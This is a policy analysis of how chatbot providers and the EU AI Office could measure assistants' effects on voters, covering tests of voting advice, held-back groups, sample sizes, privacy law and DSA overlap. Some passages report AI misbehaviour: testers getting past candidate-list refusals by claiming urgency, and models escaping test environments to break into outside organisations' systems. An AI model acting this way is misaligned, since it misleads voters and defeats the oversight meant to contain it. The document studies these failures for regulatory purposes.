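An American test covered facts about how to vote, which are easier to mark right or wrong. Researchers working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good questioned seven chatbots, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers had errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

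Such figures depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a different study that found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections. In the logistics test, Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used its API, where some safeguards may not have been active. But the non-profit says it found comparable results on the website.

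NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots gave lists of candidates after first declining. It got past most of the refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI replied that this was not how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is fair if the test is meant to estimate an effect on the population, but much weaker if it is meant to check whether a safeguard works.

Outside testers also have to deal with products that change and answers that differ between users. States United's *AI and Elections* describes how Google's AI replaced written summaries with lists of links in the middle of the study. A tester with a new account may also get different answers than someone who has used the assistant for a year. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that MIT researchers considered it too early for firm conclusions about systemic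 bias or accuracy.

Frequent testing helps with the first problem. Fortune (2025) reported that another MIT team asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily from July to November 2024, collecting more than 16 million responses. Collecting answers on this scale is cheap for a large company, but marking them is expensive, especially in Europe, where voting rules differ between countries and the EU has 24 official languages. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) treats gaps between languages as a problem alongside accuracy and sourcing, so a company can't assume that good results in English carry over to Slovak.

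### How many people ask?

Only the company and the firms that build on its model can see how often real people ask about elections. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, is a method for studying such use without reading individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and shows analysts a description of each remaining group. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* also used automated classification, on about a million conversations, and found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

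The same approach could measure slant more realistically than an outside test. A company could have a model score the political answers users actually received, then report only the average for each country. This would largely address OpenAI's objection about artificial questions. But usage records don't show whether a user believed an answer. The scoring model may also share the slant it is meant to detect, so people would have to check a sample of its scores.

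It also matters whether the company counts conversations or people. Anthropic told NPR that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one week of September 2026. Suppose the average user had ten conversations that week and nobody asked twice. Then 0.1% of users asked, and the share who asked at some point in the campaign would be higher. In a Dutch panel survey by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, about one person in ten said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice. AlgoSoc extrapolated this to 1.8 million people. That figure is based on what people expected to do, so it is probably too high.

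A company can roughly estimate exposure from a count of users and an error rate. If an assistant has 50 million users in the EU and 2% of them each ask one question about how to vote, one million people ask. If 14% of the answers are wrong, as in the American test, 140,000 people get a wrong answer. The 50 million and the 2% are invented, and the error rate might be quite different in Europe.

Not everyone exposed to an error is harmed by it. If we count only the errors that could mislead a voter, which occur in about 5.9% of answers, the number of people exposed falls to 59,000. If one in ten of them then fails to vote as a result (another invented number), the assistant keeps 5,900 people from voting.

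### Trials that last for weeks

To replace that last guess with a measurement, a company has to study people. The persuasion experiments mostly measured the effect of one conversation, but a longer trial can show whether effects build up or fade with daily use.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published such a trial on emotional reliance in 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

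The trial supports conclusions about the effects of voice and type of conversation, which the researchers assigned at random. They did not assign the amount of use, so the trial can't show that heavy use causes loneliness. Lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot more. This is confounding, in which something else affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Every participant also used the chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without one.

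A trial of political effects could use the same design. Volunteers would use either the new model or the old one for several weeks, and answer questions about parties and policies before and after. This is expensive because the company must recruit people, pay them and keep them from dropping out. Volunteers who know they are in a study may also behave differently from ordinary users. The company could rehearse the trial cheaply with models that play the part of users, but that can't establish how people would react.

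### Staggered releases and held-back groups

A company can also measure a new model's effects by withholding it from some users at random. It might release the new version to 99% of users and keep the other 1% on the old version for eight weeks. With 50 million users, the held-back group would contain 500,000 people. Because chance alone decides who is in which group, confounding is not a problem, and everyone uses the product as they normally would. The main drawback is having to run two versions at once.

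Many companies already release products in stages for safety or technical reasons. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 expert survey, lists staged release as a way to reduce risk, starting with fewer users and expanding as confidence grows. A company can use staged release to measure an effect only if it chooses the early users at random and compares them with the rest.

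Comparing countries that get a model on different dates is less reliable. Suppose Austria gets a new model in March and Portugal gets it in May. The company can compare how opinion changes in the two countries between those dates, but a corruption scandal in Vienna in April would spoil the comparison. Unplanned interruptions to access raise similar difficulties. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. This allowed a comparison with other countries, but some Italians got round the restriction by disguising their location.

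Comparing a new model with an old one suits the intermediate reading of "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which counts only the new model's additional risk. But if both models have the same slant, the comparison will show no difference, however much they influence voters. A company that wants to know the full effect also needs to compare users with people who don't use the assistant. It can pay some volunteers to stop using it for six weeks, as researchers working with Meta did with Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 American election.

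Even then, people who stop using the assistant will read something else. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich argued in the same article that AI has to be compared with existing search tools, which were never neutral either. An assistant that is wrong in 14% of its answers on voting could still leave people better informed if they would otherwise have found worse information or none. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned project on whether and when AI tools help people take part in elections.

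Spillover is harder to remove. Users talk to people in the other group, so an effect on one group can spread to the other and distort the comparison. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who had voted, and withheld it from about 600,000 others. Bond and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2012 that the reminder brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. A simple comparison of the two groups would have missed most of that effect.

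A company can limit spillover by assigning whole towns to one version or the other. But people in the same town tend to resemble each other, which makes the results less precise. With 1,000 users in each town and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the average for a town has, by the correlation formula, about 11 times the variance it would have if the outcomes were independent. The study would therefore need about 11 times as many people for the same precision.

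### How large the groups must be

For a yes-or-no outcome such as voting, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of people who vote and d is the difference to detect. The factor of 16 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. If turnout is 50% and the company wants to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points, it needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.002², or one million, people per group.

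For an opinion on a 100-point scale, the variance of people's answers replaces p(1 − p) in the formula. The table applies the formula to that case and to the earlier estimate of 5,900 lost votes, assuming 50% turnout for the votes and a standard deviation of 25 points for the opinions.

| Outcome and people studied | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout among all users | 0.2 percentage points | 1 million |
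| Turnout among all 50 million users, if 5,900 fail to vote | 0.012 percentage points | About 290 million |
| Turnout among the one million who ask how to vote, if 5,900 fail to vote | 0.59 percentage points | About 115,000 |
| Opinion of a party, among people who discuss politics with the assistant | 1 point out of 100 | 10,000 |

Two groups of 290 million people would exceed the population of the EU, so a study that found no effect on overall turnout would be very weak evidence that the assistant was harmless. Studying only the people who ask about voting reduces the required sample by a factor of 2,500, because the 98% who never ask no longer dilute the effect.

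A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can reduce the numbers further. If people's opinions before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the last figure in the table from 10,000 to about 3,600. With participants' permission, the company can link their answers to its own records of what they asked and which version replied, which avoids the difficulty of measuring use in ordinary surveys. But if participants choose how much they use the assistant, a linked survey is confounded in the same way as the loneliness result, unless the company combines it with a held-back group.

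Turnout is also hard to measure because, in much of the EU, a company can't look up who voted. It would have to ask people, and some say they voted when they didn't.

### Privacy and consent

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. The AI Act's new Article 4a may help a company look for bias in its model, but it doesn't clearly extend to tracking how users' opinions change afterwards. Properly anonymous totals fall outside the privacy rules, but the company still has to process personal data to produce them.

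Consent is therefore the safest basis for a panel, but it can bias the results. People who distrust the company, or who hold unpopular views, are more likely to refuse. If their reactions to the assistant differ from those of other users, the result won't represent the population even when the groups are large.

Experiments on voters also raise an ethical problem that privacy law doesn't settle. A company that gave some users slanted answers before a real election to measure the effect would be interfering in that election. Even Facebook's reminder, which favoured no party, probably changed who voted, and the users who saw it had not agreed to take part in a study.

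Companies can reply that they change their models all the time without asking anyone, so every update is already an experiment on the public, but nobody learns from it. This is a good argument for keeping a random group of users on the old version when the company has no reason to think either version is worse. It fails once the company knows that the old version misleads people about how to vote, because keeping half a million users on it would then mean choosing to misinform them.

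The better design is to test improvements. Everyone who asks gets the company's best answer, and a random half also get a link to the official election website. If the link raises turnout, the company learns something about how much lower turnout was with the answers alone. In studies of political slant, volunteers can discuss invented parties or a past election, or take part well before polling day and receive balanced information at the end. These precautions make the results less realistic, since people care more about a real contest. An independent ethics committee should approve any study that could affect a real election.

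### A realistic minimum

For a provider with tens of millions of European users, a reasonable minimum would have four parts:

- **A test of answers.** Before each major release, and monthly during national campaigns, the company asks at least 1,000 realistic questions for each large member state, in the local language and at the settings most people use. It reports errors and recommendations party by party, and compares them with the previous model, a search engine and, where one exists, an established voting tool.
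- **A count of people.** Through privacy-preserving analysis, the company estimates how many different people ask about politics or voting in each country. It asks its largest business customers for similar totals.
- **A trial with volunteers.** About 10,000 consenting users who discuss politics with the assistant get the new model, and as many keep the old one, for at least four weeks. A third group goes without an assistant. The company can skip the trial for a minor update if the test of answers shows no material change.
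- **An estimate with a range.** The company multiplies the results, states which numbers it measured and which it assumed, and gives a low and a high figure.

The first two parts need little more than staff time and computing. The trial is the main expense, since even at €50 per participant, 30,000 participants would cost €1.5 million. That is a lot for a small developer but little for a company that trains frontier models.

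Suppose the count shows that one million people ask for voting advice, and the test shows that between 10% and 25% of them are recommended a party that fits them worse than another would. Without a trial, the company might guess that between 2% and 10% of people follow such advice. The estimate would range from 2,000 to 25,000 redirected votes. Most of that range comes from the guess. If a trial narrowed the guess to between 4% and 6%, the estimate would range from 4,000 to 15,000.

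## What could the AI Office find out for itself?

The AI Office can learn a good deal about aggregate effects without relying on what companies choose to report. It can demand figures a provider holds, put large numbers of questions to an assistant, and appoint researchers to study its users. It probably can't order a provider to run a new trial, though it can treat missing evidence as a sign that the provider has breached Article 55. Since its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, its best-known inquiries have concerned AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

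### What each power could reveal

Suppose the AI Office receives a Model Report in which a company dismisses risks to elections in a few sentences. The Office suspects that the company's assistant favours two parties when it gives voting advice in several member states.

The AI Office would probably start with a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Here it could ask for users' complaints, internal tests of political bias, and the number of people in each country who asked the model whom to vote for. Refusing the request is itself a ground for a fine, as Stan reports, and so is giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

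If the company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks at Union level, without first finding the company's information insufficient. It may demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The AI Office would need little special access to evaluate voting advice. It could put 1,000 realistic questions to the assistant in each of the 27 member states. If the two parties received 60% of the recommendations in one country, the margin of error there would be about three percentage points. Testing ten assistants this way would produce 270,000 answers. Software can collect them cheaply, but people who know each country's parties would have to check the scoring.

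Outsiders can run the same test, as the Dutch data protection authority did, but the AI Office can also request access to an older or weaker model that the public can no longer use. It could then compare the two models, which matters because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Experts appointed by the Commission to evaluate a model under Article 92 could reasonably include a trial in which volunteers use it. A company might object that the article lets them evaluate the model but not voters. However, one stated purpose of these evaluations is to investigate systemic risks, which by definition include effects on society.

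The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can start this process with an alert under Article 90. It needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level, or that the model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. A test that found the same slant in six member states could support an alert, but a general worry that chatbots make public debate more uniform probably couldn't. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

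Article 89 gives firms that build products on a model the right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. Chapter V gives voters no such right, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a general complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, as well as a channel for these firms. The whistleblower tool could be especially useful for aggregate effects, because an employee may know that the provider measured a slant and left it out of its Model Report.

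The Commission's power to demand changes is uneven. Under Article 93, it can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but that provision doesn't mention Article 55. It can request mitigation of a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but would struggle to justify a recall over a mild slant.

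A company can avoid this dispute by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In the example, the company might promise to test its voting advice every month during election campaigns. This may be the most practical outcome, because the two sides would not have to settle what "specific to" means.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider proportionality. A company that relied on a defensible reading of an unclear definition would have a strong argument against a large fine. For aggregate effects, the Commission's powers to obtain evidence are therefore likely to matter more than its power to fine.

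### Can it demand evidence that doesn't exist yet?

If a company has already studied political slant or sorted its users' conversations by topic, the AI Office can demand the results, provided it needs them to assess compliance. The case is harder when nobody has calculated the figures or done the study.

The AI Office can probably require a provider to make new calculations from existing data. Article 91 mentions "any additional information" separately from the documents the provider has drawn up, so the power isn't limited to existing documents. EU competition law, which gives the Commission similar powers, supports this reading. In 2021 the Court of Justice upheld a request for information that Qualcomm, a chip maker, had challenged partly because of the work needed to answer it.

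Competition law also suggests a limit on such requests. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a very long request because the Commission hadn't explained its suspicions clearly enough. A request for "all data on effects on society" would be vulnerable to the same objection. The AI Office could more easily defend a request if it asked how many people in Poland requested voting advice in the four weeks before an election, and explained which part of Article 55 the answer would help it assess. It should also ask for totals rather than conversations, since people's political opinions are sensitive personal data.

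A company can't supply what it has deleted, and Article 91 doesn't expressly let the Commission order it to keep records in future. The company may also know little about people who use its model through another firm's product. Article 91 applies only to the model's provider, so the AI Office can't use it to demand figures from the other firm.

Article 91 probably doesn't let the AI Office order a provider to run a new study. A duty to supply information isn't naturally a duty to conduct research, and the AI Office has a separate power to evaluate the model itself. The best argument for the opposite view is based on Article 55. If a provider can't assess a systemic risk without a study, the results are necessary for judging whether it has complied with that article. If the AI Office couldn't demand them, a company could avoid scrutiny by never looking for a problem.

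Despite that limit, the AI Office can ask a company what evidence supports its claim that its voting advice isn't a systemic risk. If the company has none, the AI Office can conclude that the company never properly assessed the risk. It can then have its own experts run the study or accept the company's commitment to run it.

### What it has done since August 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission said it expected providers of the most advanced models to address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Code's four compulsory risks don't include threats to fundamental rights, so the Commission evidently doesn't consider providers' duty limited to those four.

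The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says the requests went to more than 30 recipients and covered safety, security and copyright. Mills dates them to 1 September, but Mätzler is closer to the process. A question about Article 55 could cover elections, since the duty extends to every systemic risk, but the AI Office doesn't appear to have said publicly that it asked about them.

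Two incidents from the summer then took up much of its attention. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that AI companies needed to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

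News broke in October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the requests as the first test of the new rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they covered subjects such as security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. A company that monitors use to catch runaway agents could also count how often people ask for voting advice, but Virkkunen was talking about keeping AI under human control.

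According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office later asked for more detail on every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these questions concerned gradual effects on society.

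*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. No fine or order under these powers appears to be public so far.

The case might fail because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. The exemption wouldn't apply to a popular assistant's aggregate effects, which arise from public use after release.

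### Where effects on society have come up

The scientific panel has come closest to taking up the subject. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, and the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, it discussed the scope of its first projects. According to the Commission, one area was "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". Sociotechnical risks depend on how people and institutions use a technology as well as on the technology itself, so slanted voting advice would fit.

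The panel was only deciding what to study, and it may still concentrate on deliberate manipulation. But its members can propose their own topics, and a signatory must consider relevant information from the AI Office when it searches for unlisted risks. If the AI Office sent signatories a panel paper about voting advice, they would find it harder to leave the subject out of that search.

The Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, met a week earlier. According to Uuk, it discussed possibly advising on AI companions or AI agents. Companions are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, and widespread emotional dependence on them would be an aggregate effect. One of the Forum's new co-chairs works for the European branch of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which objected when the Code's drafters shortened the list of compulsory risks.

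The AI Office had already explained to the companies that signed the Code how analysis of a model's use can form part of post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5. It did so on 17 July 2026, at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the Office reasoned that information about how people use a model, and how it behaves when they do, complements tests before release and informs several stages of risk assessment.

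The AI Office's explanation of what analysis of use can contribute supports counting how many voters rely on an assistant, because a company can't observe that before release. But the AI Office did not announce a new duty to analyse use, and the accounts of the meeting don't mention elections. A company could follow the explanation by looking only for users who attempt cyberattacks.

### Staff and outside help

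The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late September that put the AI safety unit at about 40. Thirty-six people is little more than one for each member state, and they also have to deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they couldn't follow the parties and voting rules of the whole Union by themselves.

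In 2025 the Commission sought contractors for technical assistance on AI safety, in a tender worth about €9 million. The tender had a separate part on sociotechnical risks, and other parts covered the Code's four compulsory risks and evaluation software. The AI Office therefore planned to get expertise on sociotechnical risks before it had the power to enforce the rules. It isn't clear from the tender how much of the work on these risks will concern elections or other aggregate effects.

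Independent evaluators are another source of expertise. The AI Office is developing a system to score them on their qualifications and their independence from providers, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* includes domain expertise among the qualities an evaluator should have. For voting advice, that should mean having people who have studied voters, so a firm that is excellent at testing cyber capabilities might not qualify.

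In January 2027, the AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records among the examples of possible access, and asks which systemic risks the method suits.

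Embedded evaluators could find out whether a company has studied political slant and what it did with the results. With access to suitable records, they could also count requests for voting advice without passing anyone's conversations to the Commission. But they would learn less about whether the advice changed votes, because a company's records contain little evidence of that.

Critics doubt that the AI Office can check enough for itself. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, their examples were computing power and evaluation results. A claim that a model has no harmful slant needs verification just as much.

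### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act addresses effects on elections more directly than the AI Act does. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The Commission enforces these duties too.

| Question | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess risks? | Services the Commission has designated, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of systemic-risk models |
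| Are elections covered? | Yes, by name | Only if the risk meets the general definition; the Code gives democratic processes as an example |
| Who checks the assessment? | An independent auditor every year, and the Commission | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for some risks |
| Can researchers get data? | Yes, including internal data if the authorities approve the researchers | No general right |
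| Does the public see the results? | Yes, with confidential parts removed | Only summaries, in limited circumstances |
| Does the law cover how a company trains its model? | Only indirectly, through the service | Yes |

Naming elections in the law hasn't been enough to produce good evidence. The large platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group analysed them in 2025 and complained that they contained too little data to verify the companies' conclusions. The companies described their policies and safeguards at length but offered few measurements of whether the safeguards worked. The group also found that the companies paid more attention to users' harmful posts than to the design of their own services. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be a report that lists many rules against election misinformation but includes no test of the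 assistant's voting advice.

Auditors can't fully make up for this, because they examine whether a company met its obligations, and the law doesn't prescribe a measure of harm to civic discourse. Researchers might produce better evidence, but the rules for requesting internal data took effect only in October 2025, more than two years after the first platforms had to comply with the law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

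ChatGPT is now designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI must comply by January 2027, so no assessment of ChatGPT's effects on elections is due before then. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. But ChatGPT doesn't search the web for every answer, and it is unclear how far the DSA's duties extend to answers it writes without searching.

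OpenAI could argue that voting advice composed without a search isn't part of the designated search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a good reply: companies must also assess their service's "related systems", and the chat function may be one. Users would gain little from a rule that protected them only when the assistant consulted a website. But the Commission hasn't settled the point, and when it designated Snapchat, it relied on the social network rather than the messaging service.

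Researchers may also learn less from ChatGPT than from a social network. They have a right to data that is publicly accessible on a designated service, but most conversations with an assistant are private. They will therefore depend more on the procedure that lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using that procedure to study whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites.

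### Could one law excuse a company from the other?

Recital 118 of the AI Act covers models built into platforms or search engines designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA). A provider that complies with the DSA is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties for such a model, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

From January 2027, OpenAI could therefore argue that it needn't assess ChatGPT's effects on elections a second time under Article 55. The argument would make sense if the first assessment were thorough, since two Commission teams would otherwise demand the same work, but much less sense if that assessment resembled the platforms' early reports.

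Even then, the presumption can't remove the duty in Article 55, because it appears only in a recital. It applies only to the extent that the model is part of the designated service, and the same model may also answer voters through hundreds of other companies' products. If OpenAI persuaded the Commission that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover chat without search, the company could hardly claim that complying with that law had dealt with the risks of such chat.

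In an analysis summarised by Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the research organisation interface treats the Digital Services Act (DSA) as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to elections. She thinks the AI Act is still needed because the DSA doesn't regulate how companies build and train models. She worries most that the Commission's two enforcement teams will work separately, and recommends that they connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. This is sensible, because a slant in a chatbot's answers may come from its training, the product's instructions or the websites it consults, and neither team might be able to tell which from its own documents.

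### What the AI Office could do under present law

The AI Office could publish guidance on how companies should search for unlisted risks, including how much evidence a company needs before it dismisses a risk to elections. The European Commission's October 2026 report on who inside a company should manage systemic risk is a useful precedent. It combines a legal analysis with best practice from other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

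Such guidance should also specify whether a company must compare its new model with weaker ones as if all were used equally or at their actual levels of use, because the choice determines whether many aggregate effects count as systemic risks. The guidance couldn't extend the Act's definition, and the Court of Justice could reject it. But a company that ignored it could no longer say it didn't know what the AI Office expected.

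The AI Office could also design a standard report on how people use each model. The proposed monthly count of users would show a model's reach but not what people use it for. For elections, a better report would give, for each member state:

- the number of people who asked about parties, candidates or how to vote;
- the share who received a recommendation;
- the results of a standard test of the answers, party by party;
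- any large change since the last report.

The AI Office has already drafted a template for a different duty, the fundamental rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must complete from December 2027. Uuk reports that the Office is seeking comments on it until 15 January. The Act expressly provides for that template but not for a usage report, so the AI Office would have to persuade signatories to adopt the report through the taskforce, or request the figures from individual providers when it needed them to assess compliance.

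Finally, the AI Office could organise studies that several providers share. Suppose five companies each run a trial in which 10,000 people use the new model, 10,000 use the old one and 10,000 use no assistant. They need 150,000 participants if they run the trials separately, but only 110,000 if they share the group without an assistant, which saves €2 million at €50 per person. An independent research body could keep each company's data confidential, and asking the same questions in every trial would make the results comparable. The research body could also recruit people who use several assistants and look for effects that no provider could find alone.

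The AI Office can't force companies to join such a study, but it can appoint independent experts to evaluate their models and can accept a company's promise to take part as a binding commitment. Researchers studying an election have to record people's opinions before the campaign begins. France will elect a president in April 2027, about three months after the Digital Services Act's additional duties for very large search engines begin to apply to ChatGPT.
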